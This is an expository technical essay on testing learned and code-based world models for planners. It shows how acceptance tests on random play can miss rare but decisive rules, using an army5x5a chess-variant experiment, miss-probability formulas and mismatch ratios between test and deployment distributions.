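# Testing world models and planners on the distribution they will be used on

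## World models, planners and the usual acceptance test

A world model is a program or learned network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by searching over a world model's predictions. Together they let a computer simulate many courses of action and carry out only the one that looks best. The idea goes back to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). Control engineers mostly derived their equations by hand, but today a neural network can learn to make the predictions from data, or a language model can write a program that makes them.

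Bad predictions lead a planner to bad choices. An acceptance test, which some papers call a gate, is the check a world model must pass before a planner may use it. Most of these tests compare the model's predictions with what really happened in a sample of situations, usually one that was easy to collect. The planner may then face quite different situations. Similarly, a company might test a language model on prompts its own staff wrote and then release it to users who write other things.

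### States, actions and policies in tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, a state is the arrangement of marks on the nine squares and whose turn it is. An action puts a mark on an empty square. A transition is a state, an action taken in that state and the state that follows. For example, an empty board, the action of putting X in the centre and the resulting board with O to move form a transition. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One policy is to take the centre if it is free and otherwise the first empty square. Another is random play, which chooses among the empty squares with equal probability.

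A world model of tic-tac-toe is a program that computes facts about the game but doesn't recommend moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) lists five functions such a program needs before a search algorithm can run on it. They return the starting position, the legal moves in a position, the position that results from a move, whether the game is over, and each player's score. Games with hidden cards need further functions to work out which hidden situations fit what a player has seen.

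### How a planner uses the model

Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planner for board games, grows a tree of possible continuations with the current position at its root. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each position s the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the average result of a so far, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, and c is a constant, often about 1.4. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves the search has tried less often. When a simulation leaves the tree, the algorithm adds the new position and estimates its value, typically by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then uses the result to update the averages along the path. When the simulations are finished, the player makes the most-visited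 move. The search gets every legal move, next position and final score from the world model, and the real game is used only when the player moves.

Model-predictive control is common where actions are continuous, as when a robot pushes a block towards a target. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, each H steps long, and runs the world model on each to predict its end state. It scores each sequence by how far the predicted end state is from the goal, keeps the best ones, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards them. Repeating this for several rounds, a procedure called the cross-entropy method, produces a plan. The planner carries out only the first few actions, then observes the new state and plans again, because prediction errors accumulate over a long simulated sequence.

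Under either method, the planner runs its model on many more states than it visits. Played states occur in the real environment while the planner acts, and queried states are those the planner runs its model on during search, including imagined ones. A wrong prediction about a position that never appears on the real board can still change the move the planner chooses.

### Code world models and latent world models

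A code world model is an ordinary program, usually in Python, written by a language model. Once written, the program runs without the language model and gives reproducible results, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists among the advantages of the approach. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues tested the approach on 18 control environments in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). A separate group tried a similar system, called WorldCoder, at about the same time.

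The most relevant version here is from Google DeepMind. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ten two-player games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them in training. Their agent first plays five games at random, recording the states, legal moves and rewards at every step. The language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives these records and a text of the rules, and writes a program. Each recorded transition becomes a set of unit tests, which automatically check that the program runs without crashing and gives the same next state, reward and legal moves as the record. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and revises the program.

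The variant that Lehrach and colleagues preferred keeps a tree of candidate programs and picks which one to revise next, favouring those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when a program passes every test or when it has made 500 calls to the language model. Connect Four took two calls and backgammon about seventeen. For gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase at the end of each hand, the system used all 500 calls and the program still failed roughly a fifth of its tests.

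More recent systems start from messier data. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) produces programs for four Atari games from recorded play and a short file of facts about each game. *From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) builds programs for eight browser games from video footage and a log of the player's inputs. Its finished programs take 0.293 seconds per step, compared with 4.526 seconds when the same vision-language model is called at every step. This speedup is much of the practical reason to write a world model as a program once and reuse it.

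A latent world model is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an observation o, such as a camera image, into a vector z, and the predictor uses that vector and an action a to predict the next vector: ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ). The model is called "latent" because it predicts these vectors and never has to produce an image. Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one GPU, using only recorded frames and actions. The recordings can come from near-expert or exploratory behaviour, as long as they "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics". This condition is important, but the training procedure doesn't check it.

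### What the usual tests check

The standard measure for a code world model is transition accuracy, the fraction of sampled transitions on which the program agrees with the true game. Definitions differ slightly. Dainese and colleagues give a third of the credit each for the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode signal, while Aguilar Martín counts agreement on the next state. The pass mark can be 100%, and usually is, because a program's prediction of the next tic-tac-toe board is either right or wrong.

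Once the programs were finished, Lehrach and colleagues ran a broader check on 10,000 new transitions from 100 games. Each player was randomly chosen to either move at random or use tree search on the true rules, so the sample included some competent play. Among the five games without hidden information, four programs had an accuracy of 1.0000 and the backgammon program had 0.9993. In matches against a planner that had the true rules, the agents using the four perfect-scoring programs did roughly as well as their opponent, while the backgammon agent lost more than nine games in ten. It is impossible to tell from the accuracy figure alone whether the 0.07% of transitions the backgammon program got wrong contributed to those losses.

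A latent model almost never predicts a vector exactly, so an exact match can't serve as its pass mark. Instead, researchers hold out some recorded trajectories from training and use them to compute the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² between the predicted vector and the vector the encoder produces for what actually came next. The average of these distances is the held-out prediction error. It measures only how close the predictions are to recorded futures, in units that the model's own encoder defines.

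Those units can mislead badly. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which LeWorldModel was trained without the term that keeps its vectors spread out. The encoder collapsed, giving nearly the same vector for everything, which makes prediction trivial. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, and success fell on every task. Healthy models do not behave like this, but the case shows that a small error can be easy to obtain. Min and colleagues add that a planner needs correct differences between the outcomes of alternative actions from the same state, which average prediction error does not directly measure. Papers on latent models therefore also report how often planning succeeds, though a success rate scores the model and the planner together, as *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) points out.

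### Test distribution and deployment distribution

Transition accuracy and prediction error are both averages, and an average depends on what goes into it. The test distribution is how often each situation occurs in the data on which somebody evaluates the model. The deployment distribution is how often each situation occurs in the model's intended use. Write e(x) for the model's error on situation x (0 or 1 for a program) and D(x) for the share of situations that are x. The overall error is then

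E = Σₓ D(x)·e(x).

The model determines e, and whoever assembles the test determines D. Suppose a program mishandles one kind of move and gets everything else right. If that move makes up one in a thousand test transitions and one in ten transitions in real use, the same program has an error of 0.1% on the test and 10% in use. Dong and colleagues separately report offline accuracy, measured on fixed recorded states that include a session of random play, and online accuracy, measured on the states that come up while a planner is playing.

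Random play is a convenient source of test data, and there are good reasons to use it. It takes very little computation, because a program only has to pick legal moves at random until the game ends. A tree-search player in the set-up of Lehrach and colleagues runs 1,000 simulations before each move, and each simulation can involve ten random playouts, so choosing one move may take as much computation as thousands of random games. Random play also needs no trained player. For a new game there may be no strong player available, and getting one was the point of building a world model.

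Another attraction of random play is that every reachable position can turn up eventually, because every legal action has some chance in every state. An archive of expert games can miss whole families of positions because experts avoid them. The chance that random play produces a particular position or sequence of moves may be small, however. Even in tic-tac-toe, nine random moves fill the board in one particular order with probability 1 in 362,880 (1/9!).

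### Adequate for what?

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on the job, and philosophers of science have studied this question for scientific models generally. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than only how accurately and completely it represents its target. Parker defines a model as adequate for a purpose in some type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who is using the model, by what method and in what circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a storm-surge model used to predict whether the sea will pass set danger levels at particular places on the US coast within 48 hours. The claim of adequacy covers only hurricane forecasters who follow their normal procedure in a climate like today's.

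One could object that this blames the model for its user's failings, since a superb model would count as inadequate in the hands of a clumsy user. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that use, and that people often want to know whether a model will do the job with the methods they actually have. This reply also applies well to world models, because the planner is part of the method, so the same model can be adequate with one planner and inadequate with another.

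In a small example, Aguilar Martín had a language model write tic-tac-toe as a program, confirmed that it passed a test on random games, and then compared it with the true rules across all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 transitions. Every next position, final score and end-of-game verdict matched, but in 880 positions where somebody had already won, the program still listed the empty squares as legal moves. This is harmless for tree search, since the planner never requests the legal moves of a finished game. A teaching app that used the same program to highlight the available squares would wrongly show that play could continue. Parker makes the general point about climate products in *Evaluating the adequacy-for-purpose of downscaling methods and products*, writing that a product that is "grossly inaccurate in some respects" may be entirely adequate for the purpose at hand.

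Parker's account also lets us classify the acceptance test as direct or indirect. A direct test of adequacy examines the model in a sample of the uses in question, and it is stronger when the sample is large and random. An indirect test examines the model in some other use, so the evaluator has to allow for the differences. In Parker's example, a model predicts how radioactive material would spread around a local reactor. Good results from places with simple terrain may lend it only weak support if the land near the reactor is more complex.

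Accuracy on random games is an indirect test of a world model that a planner will search. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can check every position instead. In a larger game, testers have to argue that random games exercise the rules that matter in planned ones. Aguilar Martín constructed a game where that argument fails and a program with a perfect test score goes on to lose.

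## How a random test misses a decisive error

An omitted rule is dangerous when planned games trigger it often and random games rarely do. Few rules fit this description. Aguilar Martín had to search for one and finally found it in army5x5a, a small chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues had invented for their own experiments.

Two players each have a general, infantry and cavalry on a five-by-five board. The pieces move differently from ordinary chess pieces, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín's version stops after 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The base game is a draw if it reaches this limit. The experiment adds the "material rule", under which the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive at move 100. The name comes from chess, where "material" means the pieces on the board.

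Only 5.2% of 3,000 random games reached move 100, and in about half of those the two sides had the same number of pieces, so the game was a draw anyway. The material rule produced a winner in 76 games. Its rarity, the probability that one random game triggers it, is therefore 76/3,000, or 0.0253. Planned games last longer because a player that searches ahead protects its general. Aguilar Martín puts the share of planned games that the rule decides at about half. That figure must be rough, since the highest reported share of planned games reaching move 100 is 43%, but the rule still decides a much larger share of planned games than of random ones.

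Suppose a program has every rule right except that it declares a draw at move 100 regardless of who has more pieces. Under the true rules, a player who is one piece behind at move 90 is losing and has ten moves to recover. A search that uses the faulty program values this position as roughly a draw, so the planner has no reason to win the piece back, and earlier in the game it had little reason to avoid losing it.

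### What the missing rule costs

Aguilar Martín ran two experiments to measure how much the error hurts play, one with hand-written programs and one with programs from a language model. The two hand-written programs differ only in the material rule, so any difference in results comes from that rule. Both players used Monte Carlo tree search with 600 simulations per move, and every game was played under the true rules. In 2,400 games, both players used the true rules in their search. In another 2,400, one player instead used the program without the material rule.

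A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. When both players planned with the true rules, the player under study scored 0.495 per game, close to the 0.5 expected of equal opponents. When it planned with the faulty program, which is missing a rule, it scored 0.404. The difference of 0.091 is the play cost, the drop in average game score caused by planning with the faulty program instead of the true rules.

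Games that share a random seed are not fully independent, so Aguilar Martín also computed the difference separately for each of the 20 seeds. The 95% interval for the average difference is 0.065 to 0.117. The difference for individual seeds ranged from zero, in two of them, to 0.19. Smaller runs had given higher estimates, about 0.12 with three seeds and 0.13 with five.

In the second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the program from the game's rules, with the material rule left out, and records of about 40 random games. It had up to five rounds to correct any mismatches with the recorded transitions. The game was probably not in the model's training data, because Lehrach and colleagues published it after that data ended. When Aguilar Martín asked GPT-5.4 about the game's details, it answered that it did not know them.

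Aguilar Martín ran this procedure with 20 seeds. In ten of them, the sample included at least one game decided by the material rule, and all ten programs failed because a program without the rule can't reproduce the recorded result. The other ten samples included no such game. Nine of those programs passed, and the tenth failed because the language model got the base game wrong.

The nine programs that passed scored 0.345 over 1,080 games, against 0.499 for the true rules on the same seeds. The average loss was 0.154 (interval 0.135 to 0.173), and all nine scored below the true rules. This loss is clearly larger than the hand-written program's 0.091, probably because a language model's program has other small faults as well. When GPT-5.4-mini received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and the loss was only 0.024. The hand-written comparison is therefore the better estimate of how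 much the rule itself affects the score, while 0.154 is the loss a developer would see from the whole procedure after an unlucky sample.

### How an average hides the error

Measuring accuracy on the states that come up when the planner plays would not have helped much here. The programs that passed agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states in their own planners' games. On states from games between planners with the true rules, the measured drop in accuracy was zero.

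A random test can miss a decisive error because a game has many positions but only one result. If a game lasts 100 moves and the program gets only the ending wrong, it is right on about 99% of positions, even if every game ends that way. If the rule it gets wrong decides a fraction q of games, and a game has L positions, the error rate is about q/L. For a rule that decides a quarter of all 50-move games, that is half a percentage point. The error rate was even lower in army5x5a, because two planners using the same program tend to keep equal numbers of pieces, and the faulty program gives the right answer when they do. Aguilar Martín found that positions at the move limit with unequal material made up less than 1% of visited states.

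The harm does not shrink in the same proportion, because tree search updates the value estimate of every position along a simulated path. One wrong result at move 100 can distort the value of much earlier decisions, even in positions where the program predicts the next state perfectly.

Dilution also explains why the pass mark for a code world model should be exactly 100%. Random games of army5x5a last 32 moves on average, so 40 of them contain about 1,280 transitions. A single game that contradicts the program lowers its accuracy to about 99.92%. With a pass mark of 99.9%, the faulty program would be accepted even though the evidence against it was in the sample. (Some of the rejected programs in the experiment did stall at about 0.999.)

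Some independent evidence suggests that endings are a weak point. *Tycho* (2026) examines agents that write programs to model the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the rules. The programs captured the outcomes of games less well than ordinary transitions, and in one game the program modelled the mechanics but not the objective. The variant that matched transitions best did not play best, although this comparison rests on single runs.

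### The chance that every random game misses the rule

With a pass mark of 100%, a program that lacks the material rule passes only if no game in the sample triggers that rule. The probability of this is easy to derive. Let r be the rule's rarity. One random game avoids the rule with probability 1 − r. The games are independent, because each starts afresh and the players choose their moves at random, so the probabilities multiply. The chance that N games all miss the rule is

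P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ,

which is close to e^(−Nr) when r is small. For the material rule and 40 games, this is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. In the language-model experiment, about seven of the 20 samples should therefore have missed the rule. Ten did, which is well within chance.

To find how many games a tester needs, set the miss probability equal to an acceptable risk δ and solve for N:

N = ln δ / ln(1 − r).

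Bringing the risk of missing this rule below 5% takes 117 random games, and bringing it below 1% takes 180. The number needed for the 5% level is about 3/r. But r is estimated from 76 hits in 3,000 games, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.2%, and the 5% level could take anywhere from 94 to 147 games. The five random games that Lehrach and colleagues used would miss a rule this rare 88% of the time, so their system depended heavily on the accompanying text to state every rule.

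N counts only fresh games. Checking a revised program against the same 40 records adds no new chance of seeing the rule, and in the main experiment of *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), the records used to write the program were also the acceptance test. Aguilar Martín proves that a separate test sample helps because the two sample sizes add in the exponent. With 40 games for writing the program and 40 new ones for testing it, the chance that the rule appears in neither sample is (1 − r)⁸⁰, or 13%. The proof assumes that a program written without seeing the rule will lack it.

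Fresh games can also mislead if the tester keeps drawing new samples until the program passes. In one set of runs, Aguilar Martín tested each revision on a new batch of 120 games and stopped at the first perfect score. One batch misses the material rule only 4.6% of the time. Over as many as seven batches, however, the chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.954⁷, or 28%. Six of the 20 programs by GPT-5.4-mini passed this way without the rule, close to the expected number, as did three of the 20 by a larger model. (Other batches did contain the rule, but hardly any of that evidence reached the models, because the error messages left out the correct results. In a smaller run whose messages included them, the programs still lacked the rule.)

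When a sample misses the rule, the program with the rule and the program without it give identical answers on every recorded transition, so any score computed from those answers, such as accuracy or likelihood, is the same for both. Only outside information can distinguish them, such as a fuller statement of the rules or a prior belief that games of this kind usually have a tiebreak.

### Expected harm and its threshold

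A faulty program does no harm if the test rejects it. The expected harm is therefore the play cost multiplied by the chance that the test misses the fault:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

For the hand-written program and 40 games, that is 0.091 × 0.358, or about 0.033. This is an average over all the samples a tester might draw. The loss is zero if the sample includes the rule and the full 0.091 if it doesn't.

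The formula separates rarity, which is easy to measure because it needs only random games, from play cost, which needs thousands of games between planners. Aguilar Martín measured the play cost at one move limit with many games, then varied the limit to make the rule more or less rare, playing 3,000 random games at each setting. A lower limit makes the rule more common because more random games are still going when they reach it. The table gives the resulting miss probabilities. The last column uses the play cost of 0.091. Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounded 0.12, which makes the harm about a third larger but doesn't change the pattern.

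| Move limit | Rarity | 20 games miss it | 40 games miss it | 80 games miss it | Expected harm with 40 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.337 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.208 | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.000 |
| 60 | 0.107 | 10% | 1.1% | under 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 80 | 0.056 | 32% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 0.033 |
| 120 | 0.011 | 80% | 63% | 40% | 0.058 |
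| 140 | 0.007 | 87% | 77% | 59% | 0.070 |

With 40 games, the expected harm is close to zero as long as at least one random game in ten triggers the rule. For rarer rules it climbs quickly, then levels off near the full harm the error does in play. A larger sample moves the threshold towards rarer rules, but for any fixed number of games, some rules are rare enough for the test to miss.

The miss probability follows from the rules of probability and is exact for independent games. The play cost is a measurement for this game, planner and opponent. Using one play cost for the whole table also assumes that it stays about the same as the move limit changes. A separate run with a limit of 30 gives some support for this, with a play cost of 0.112, in the same range as the results at 100. The share of planned games that reached the limit also changed little between limits of 30 and 100. Aguilar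 Martín treats the constancy as an empirical regularity, and it might not hold in another game.

The average number of points a planner loses by using a faulty program can't exceed the probability that it queries the faulty part at least once during a game. Suppose two copies of the same planner, one with the true rules and one with the faulty program, play the same opponent with the same random numbers. The two games are identical until the planner first queries its model about a situation that the faulty program gets wrong. If it never does, the results are the same, and if it does, they differ by at most one point. Queries about positions the planner only imagines also count, so the states reached in play can understate the risk. For army5x5a, Aguilar Martín reports how often played games reach the move limit but not how often the search does, so the bound can't be calculated from the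 reported figures.

When a language model writes the program, the program and its play cost depend on the sample, so multiplying an average play cost by the miss probability is no longer exact. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* shows that the correct figure is the average cost of the programs that pass times the share that pass. In the GPT-5.4-mini experiment, this gives 0.154 × 9/20, or about 0.07 per attempt. The formula also leaves out every harm unrelated to an unseen rule, such as a program that gets ordinary moves wrong in ways the sample did not expose.

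### Where a random test is good enough

Aguilar Martín built the material rule because earlier attempts to find a problem had failed. In those attempts, GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote programs for three games from complete rules and 40 random games. The games were a six-by-six version of tic-tac-toe with four in a row to win, army5x5a without the material rule, and Trike, in which players move a shared pawn and place discs. Of 30 programs, 23 passed the test, and their accuracy was at most 0.008 lower on states from planned games than on random play. When the language model wrote programs without the rules, all of its programs for army5x5a and Trike failed the test.

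This is encouraging for random testing, but dilution limits what one can conclude from it. A small drop in accuracy alone can't show that a program is safe to plan with, because the programs that lacked the material rule also showed very small drops and still lost.

The tic-tac-toe program doesn't have this problem. Aguilar Martín checked it in all 5,478 reachable positions, and the program that passed the random test was also correct wherever it mattered to a planner. Trike already has more than three million reachable positions on a board of side six, so the same check soon requires a lot of computation.

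The matches that Lehrach and colleagues ran are also reassuring. Their army5x5a program, one of the four with perfect test accuracy, had no material rule to omit. It won 67, lost 60 and drew 73 of 200 games against a planner with the true rules. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports another success in a simulated software project, where a planner looked three steps ahead. Planning with a program that matched the environment exactly scored 7.5, the same as planning with the environment itself, while random actions scored 3.8. An exact copy has to give the same result, but it is hard to know from a sample that a copy is exact.

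Before choosing the material rule, Aguilar Martín tried six other special rules, five in Connect Four and one in army5x5a. For each, Aguilar Martín measured how often the rule decided a random game and how much worse a planner did without the rule. The last column below is calculated from those frequencies using the miss formula.

| Special rule | Random games it decides | Effect on planned play | 40 games miss it |
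|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four: last player to move on a full board wins | 0% | none | nearly always |
| Connect Four: four in a row in a corner loses | 3% | weak | 30% |
| Connect Four: filling the top centre square wins | 12% | strong | 0.6% |
| Connect Four: three in a vertical line in the centre wins | 23% | strong | under 0.1% |
| Connect Four: a two-by-two square wins | 38% | strong | under 0.1% |
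| army5x5a: infantry breaking through wins | 75% | strong | under 0.1% |

Every rule that mattered came up often enough for 40 random games to catch it, and the two rules they could miss did little or no harm. Aguilar Martín attributes this to random players in these cases reaching by chance anything a planner can force. Six hand-picked rules are too few to show how often this holds in general, but they suggest that rules like the material rule are uncommon. Aguilar Martín does not claim that most games have one.

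### The same failure outside board games

The army5x5a result comes from one author, who designed the rule to be missed and used one family of planners, Monte Carlo tree search. "Planned play" there means the moves that planner chooses, which may be far from the best possible play. The missing rule might matter more or less against a stronger opponent. Aguilar Martín's follow-up removes the restriction to one family of planners by repeating the experiment on control tasks with two others.

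The simplest task is a cart on a track with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right end, but a wall blocks the way to the right. The faulty program models the cart's motion exactly but omits the wall. When the wall is far away, random pushes hit it in as few as 0.24% of runs, so a test of 40 such runs would have a 91% chance of never hitting it. A planner that uses the true dynamics drives left and collects the small reward. A planner that uses the faulty program predicts that the cart will coast through to the large reward, so it drives right, spends every episode stuck against the wall, and loses essentially all the available reward.

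The cart shows more clearly than army5x5a how search can make a fault worse. The model's error is exactly where it predicts the highest reward, and a planner searches for high predicted reward. Aguilar Martín worked out the part of the cart's state space where the random test was sure to catch an error as large as the missing wall. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell there.

The fault is harmless, however, if the planner never considers plans that reach the wall. In an early version of the experiment, the planner drew each push in a candidate plan independently. Pushes to the left and right mostly cancelled out, so the imagined cart never got near the large reward or the wall. The true model and the faulty one, which lacked the wall, therefore ranked all the plans identically. The problem returned when plans held one push for several steps. A change to the planner alone can make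 a harmless error serious, so a program that was safe with an old planner needs a new test when the planner changes.

The follow-up found the same effect with a pendulum that hits a stop and with a vehicle that gets stuck in patches of ground. These results show that the failure does not depend on board games or tree search. But the same author built all three tasks, and they don't measure how often the failure occurs in models people build for ordinary use.

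### Comparing where random and planned games go

A tester can look for this danger before any program exists by playing random and planned games on the true rules or a trusted simulator, and counting how often each kind reaches the same broad regions of the game. Aguilar Martín used game length for this comparison while looking for a suitable game. In army5x5a, 43% of planned games ran to move 100, compared with 3% of random games. Trike, the larger tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four showed no such difference. That difference was enough to identify army5x5a as the place to put a hidden rule.

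A later measurement used 120 games of each kind per setting and 300 simulations per planned move. Whether random or planned games reached the move limit more often depended on the limit. With a limit of 30 moves, 44% of random games reached it, compared with 18% of planned games. With a limit of 100, 6.7% of random games reached it, compared with 27.5% of planned games. Random testing therefore covers the end of the game well with the 30-move limit but poorly with the 100-move limit. These percentages are not comparable with the 43% and 3% because the settings differ.

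Testers can use the miss formula with such counts to decide whether a random test is enough. Forty random games have a 95% chance of including any given event that occurs in at least 7.2% of random games. If planned games often enter a region that fewer than 7.2% of random games enter, the tester needs to run more random games or check that region separately. Finding such a region takes few planned games. Thirty have a 96% chance of including any given region that a tenth of planned games reach, whereas measuring the effect on play took thousands of games.

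The comparison can mislead in both directions. A difference is harmless if the region contains no special rule. A region can also look better covered than it is, because reaching it may not trigger the rule. Random games of army5x5a reached the move limit about twice as often as they triggered the material rule, since equal material still meant a draw. The result also depends on what the tester counts. Comparing game lengths revealed the problem in army5x5a, but comparing how often the first player won might not have.

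## Deciding which states and goals count as deployment

In the planned games of army5x5a, Aguilar Martín had a planner play a copy of itself from the standard opening, with a fixed number of simulations per move. A weaker opponent or a longer search would have led to other positions. Planned play has no single distribution, so an evaluator has to choose the planner, opponents, goals, starting states and disturbances that represent the intended use. The evaluator should also record these choices, because each one can change how often a given fault occurs.

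### The mismatch ratio

The mismatch ratio of a region R is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test:

m(R) = P_deploy(R) / P_test(R).

Suppose a model is wrong throughout one region and right everywhere else. If the region makes up 0.1% of the test distribution and 30% of the deployment distribution, a mismatch ratio of 300, the model's error rate is 0.1% in testing and 30% in use. Even requiring a perfect test score may not catch this, because a sample of 1,000 independent test transitions has a 37% chance of including none from the region.

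Most models have errors scattered over many situations, and for them the ratio gives an upper limit on deployment error. If no situation is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment error is at most M times the test error, because each situation adds its probability times its error to the overall error, and moving from test to deployment multiplies each of those terms by at most M. This limit is useful when M = 2, but when M = 300, a test error of 0.1% guarantees only that the deployment error is at most 30%.

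For random play, M is finite but can be very large. Aguilar Martín proves that if a player never has more than b legal moves and no game lasts longer than d moves, no other way of playing makes any set of positions more than bᵈ times as likely as random play does. With three options and eight moves, this bound is 6,561. Recordings of one fixed strategy have no such limit, because the strategy may never make some moves, and then M is infinite.

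The ratio also depends on the rules and on what the evaluator counts. In the earlier counts of army5x5a games that reached the move limit, the ratio was about 4 with a limit of 100 moves and about 0.4 with a limit of 30. Counting transitions instead of games would give a lower ratio at the 100-move limit, because planned games last longer and so add more transitions to the total.

### Played states and queried states

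A planner can query its world model on far more states than it visits. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested latent world models with a standard version of the cross-entropy method, which tries 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. Each plan has five blocks of five actions, and the model makes one prediction per block. Choosing a plan therefore takes 45,000 predictions and carrying it out takes five blocks, so the model predicts 9,000 transitions for each one that happens.

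Those imagined transitions need not resemble the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) points out that a planner usually draws its first candidates without regard to which actions were recorded. The paper proves that the model's error on these candidates is at most its error on recorded actions plus a penalty, which grows with the difference between the two distributions and is zero when they match. This bound covers only one prediction step and no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its candidates. Gradient-based planners, which repeatedly adjust a plan to improve its predicted outcome, have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that nothing keeps their plans close to recorded behaviour, and that the plans lead the model into states that were rare or absent in training.

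An evaluator should count both the states that occurred in play and the states the planner queried, since the queried states could have influenced what happened. Played states alone leave out wrong predictions that changed the plan but were about states that never occurred. Queried states also include thousands from poor candidate plans, where a wrong prediction is harmless unless it makes the plan look good.

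Queried states are harder to check. In a board game, the true rules determine the right answer for any legal position, but a faulty program can lead the search into positions that the true rules don't allow. A robot's imagined plan has no recorded outcome, and the only way to get one is to return the robot or simulator to the starting state and carry out the plan. Tian and colleagues did this only for the planner's current best plan after each round, which takes 30 runs per problem instead of 9,000.

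### Play cost cannot exceed the chance of a bad query

The limit on play cost from the previous section is another reason to look at queried states, and it holds for any game. Let E be the set of queries that the candidate model answers differently from the true rules, q the probability that the planner queries E at least once during a game, and W the expected score. Aguilar Martín proves that

|W(true rules) − W(candidate)| ≤ q.

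The proof uses the earlier comparison of two games with the same random seeds, one planned with the true rules and one with the candidate. The games are identical until the first query in E, so either both contain such a query or neither does. Their scores can differ only if both do, which happens with probability q, and then by at most 1.

q is the same whichever of the two models the planner searches, so a tester who has the true rules can measure it before any candidate exists. The tester doesn't know E in advance but can choose a broader region that would contain the suspected errors, such as every position at the move limit. The argument still holds as long as this region contains all of the candidate's errors.

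The proof requires the planner's choices to depend only on the model's outputs and the seed. A planner that searches for two seconds per move breaks this condition, because a faster program allows more simulations. The opponent must also be the same in both games, which rules out someone who has studied the faulty program and prepared a trap for it.

The value of q is informative mainly when it is small, because it is then strong evidence of safety. A tree search with hundreds of simulations per move may look at almost every kind of position at some point, which puts the upper limit on the loss in play close to 1. In army5x5a, the measured loss was 0.091 points per game, and planned games reached the move limit 27.5% of the time. If the search queries the material rule about that often, the missing rule loses about a third of a point in each game where it is queried.

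### Changing the model changes the distribution

The deployment distribution depends partly on the model being tested, because the model's predictions determine the plans and the plans determine which states occur. An evaluator who tests one model on states collected while another was in use is therefore testing it on the other model's distribution.

The planner also tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose 300 candidate plans are equally good, and the model's errors in judging them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The plan with the best predicted result will look nearly three standard deviations better than it is, because choosing the best prediction favors overestimates even when the model has no overall bias. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, describes the same tendency to select model errors in regions where the model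 had no training.

Tian and colleagues measured the effect by running the planner on 148 problems in which an agent has to get through a door in a wall. They used DINO-WM, a latent world model built on a pretrained image encoder, and carried out the current plan in the simulator after each round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved. In all 61 cases where the two plans could be compared, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

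Limiting the planner's actions to the range of the training data cut the 52% to 37% on this task, which suggests that extreme actions were part of the problem. The limit made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where only 3% of the actions were outside the range to begin with. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

A longer search can replace a plan that works with one that fails, but this doesn't happen with every planner and model. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, including two where it failed on none. A longer search therefore changes the deployment distribution that an evaluator has to test, even when the model stays the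 same. Any repair to the model also changes that distribution, so developers who retrain on the states their planner reaches usually do it in several rounds.

### The candidate's planner, a reference planner or an equilibrium player

The obvious source of test states is the planner that will be deployed, running on the candidate model. The states it visits show where the model's overestimates lead it, but they can hide underestimates. Suppose a model of a building wrongly contains a wall across a short corridor. The planner always takes the long way round, so it never visits the corridor. The model can then be right about every state the planner visits, even though the planner loses time on every trip.

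A reference planner, which runs on the true rules or a trusted simulator, would use the corridor and expose the mistake. But a test on only the states it reaches in play can miss an overestimate. In the earlier cart example, a planner with the true dynamics drives left to the small reward and never touches the wall on the right. A program that omits the wall would get a perfect score on the states from those runs.

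Running both planners covers both cases. If only the reference planner is available, its queries are more informative than its moves. The proof above shows that the two planners query the error region at least once in the same share of runs. For example, a reference planner that evaluates driving right will query the wall, even though it then goes left.

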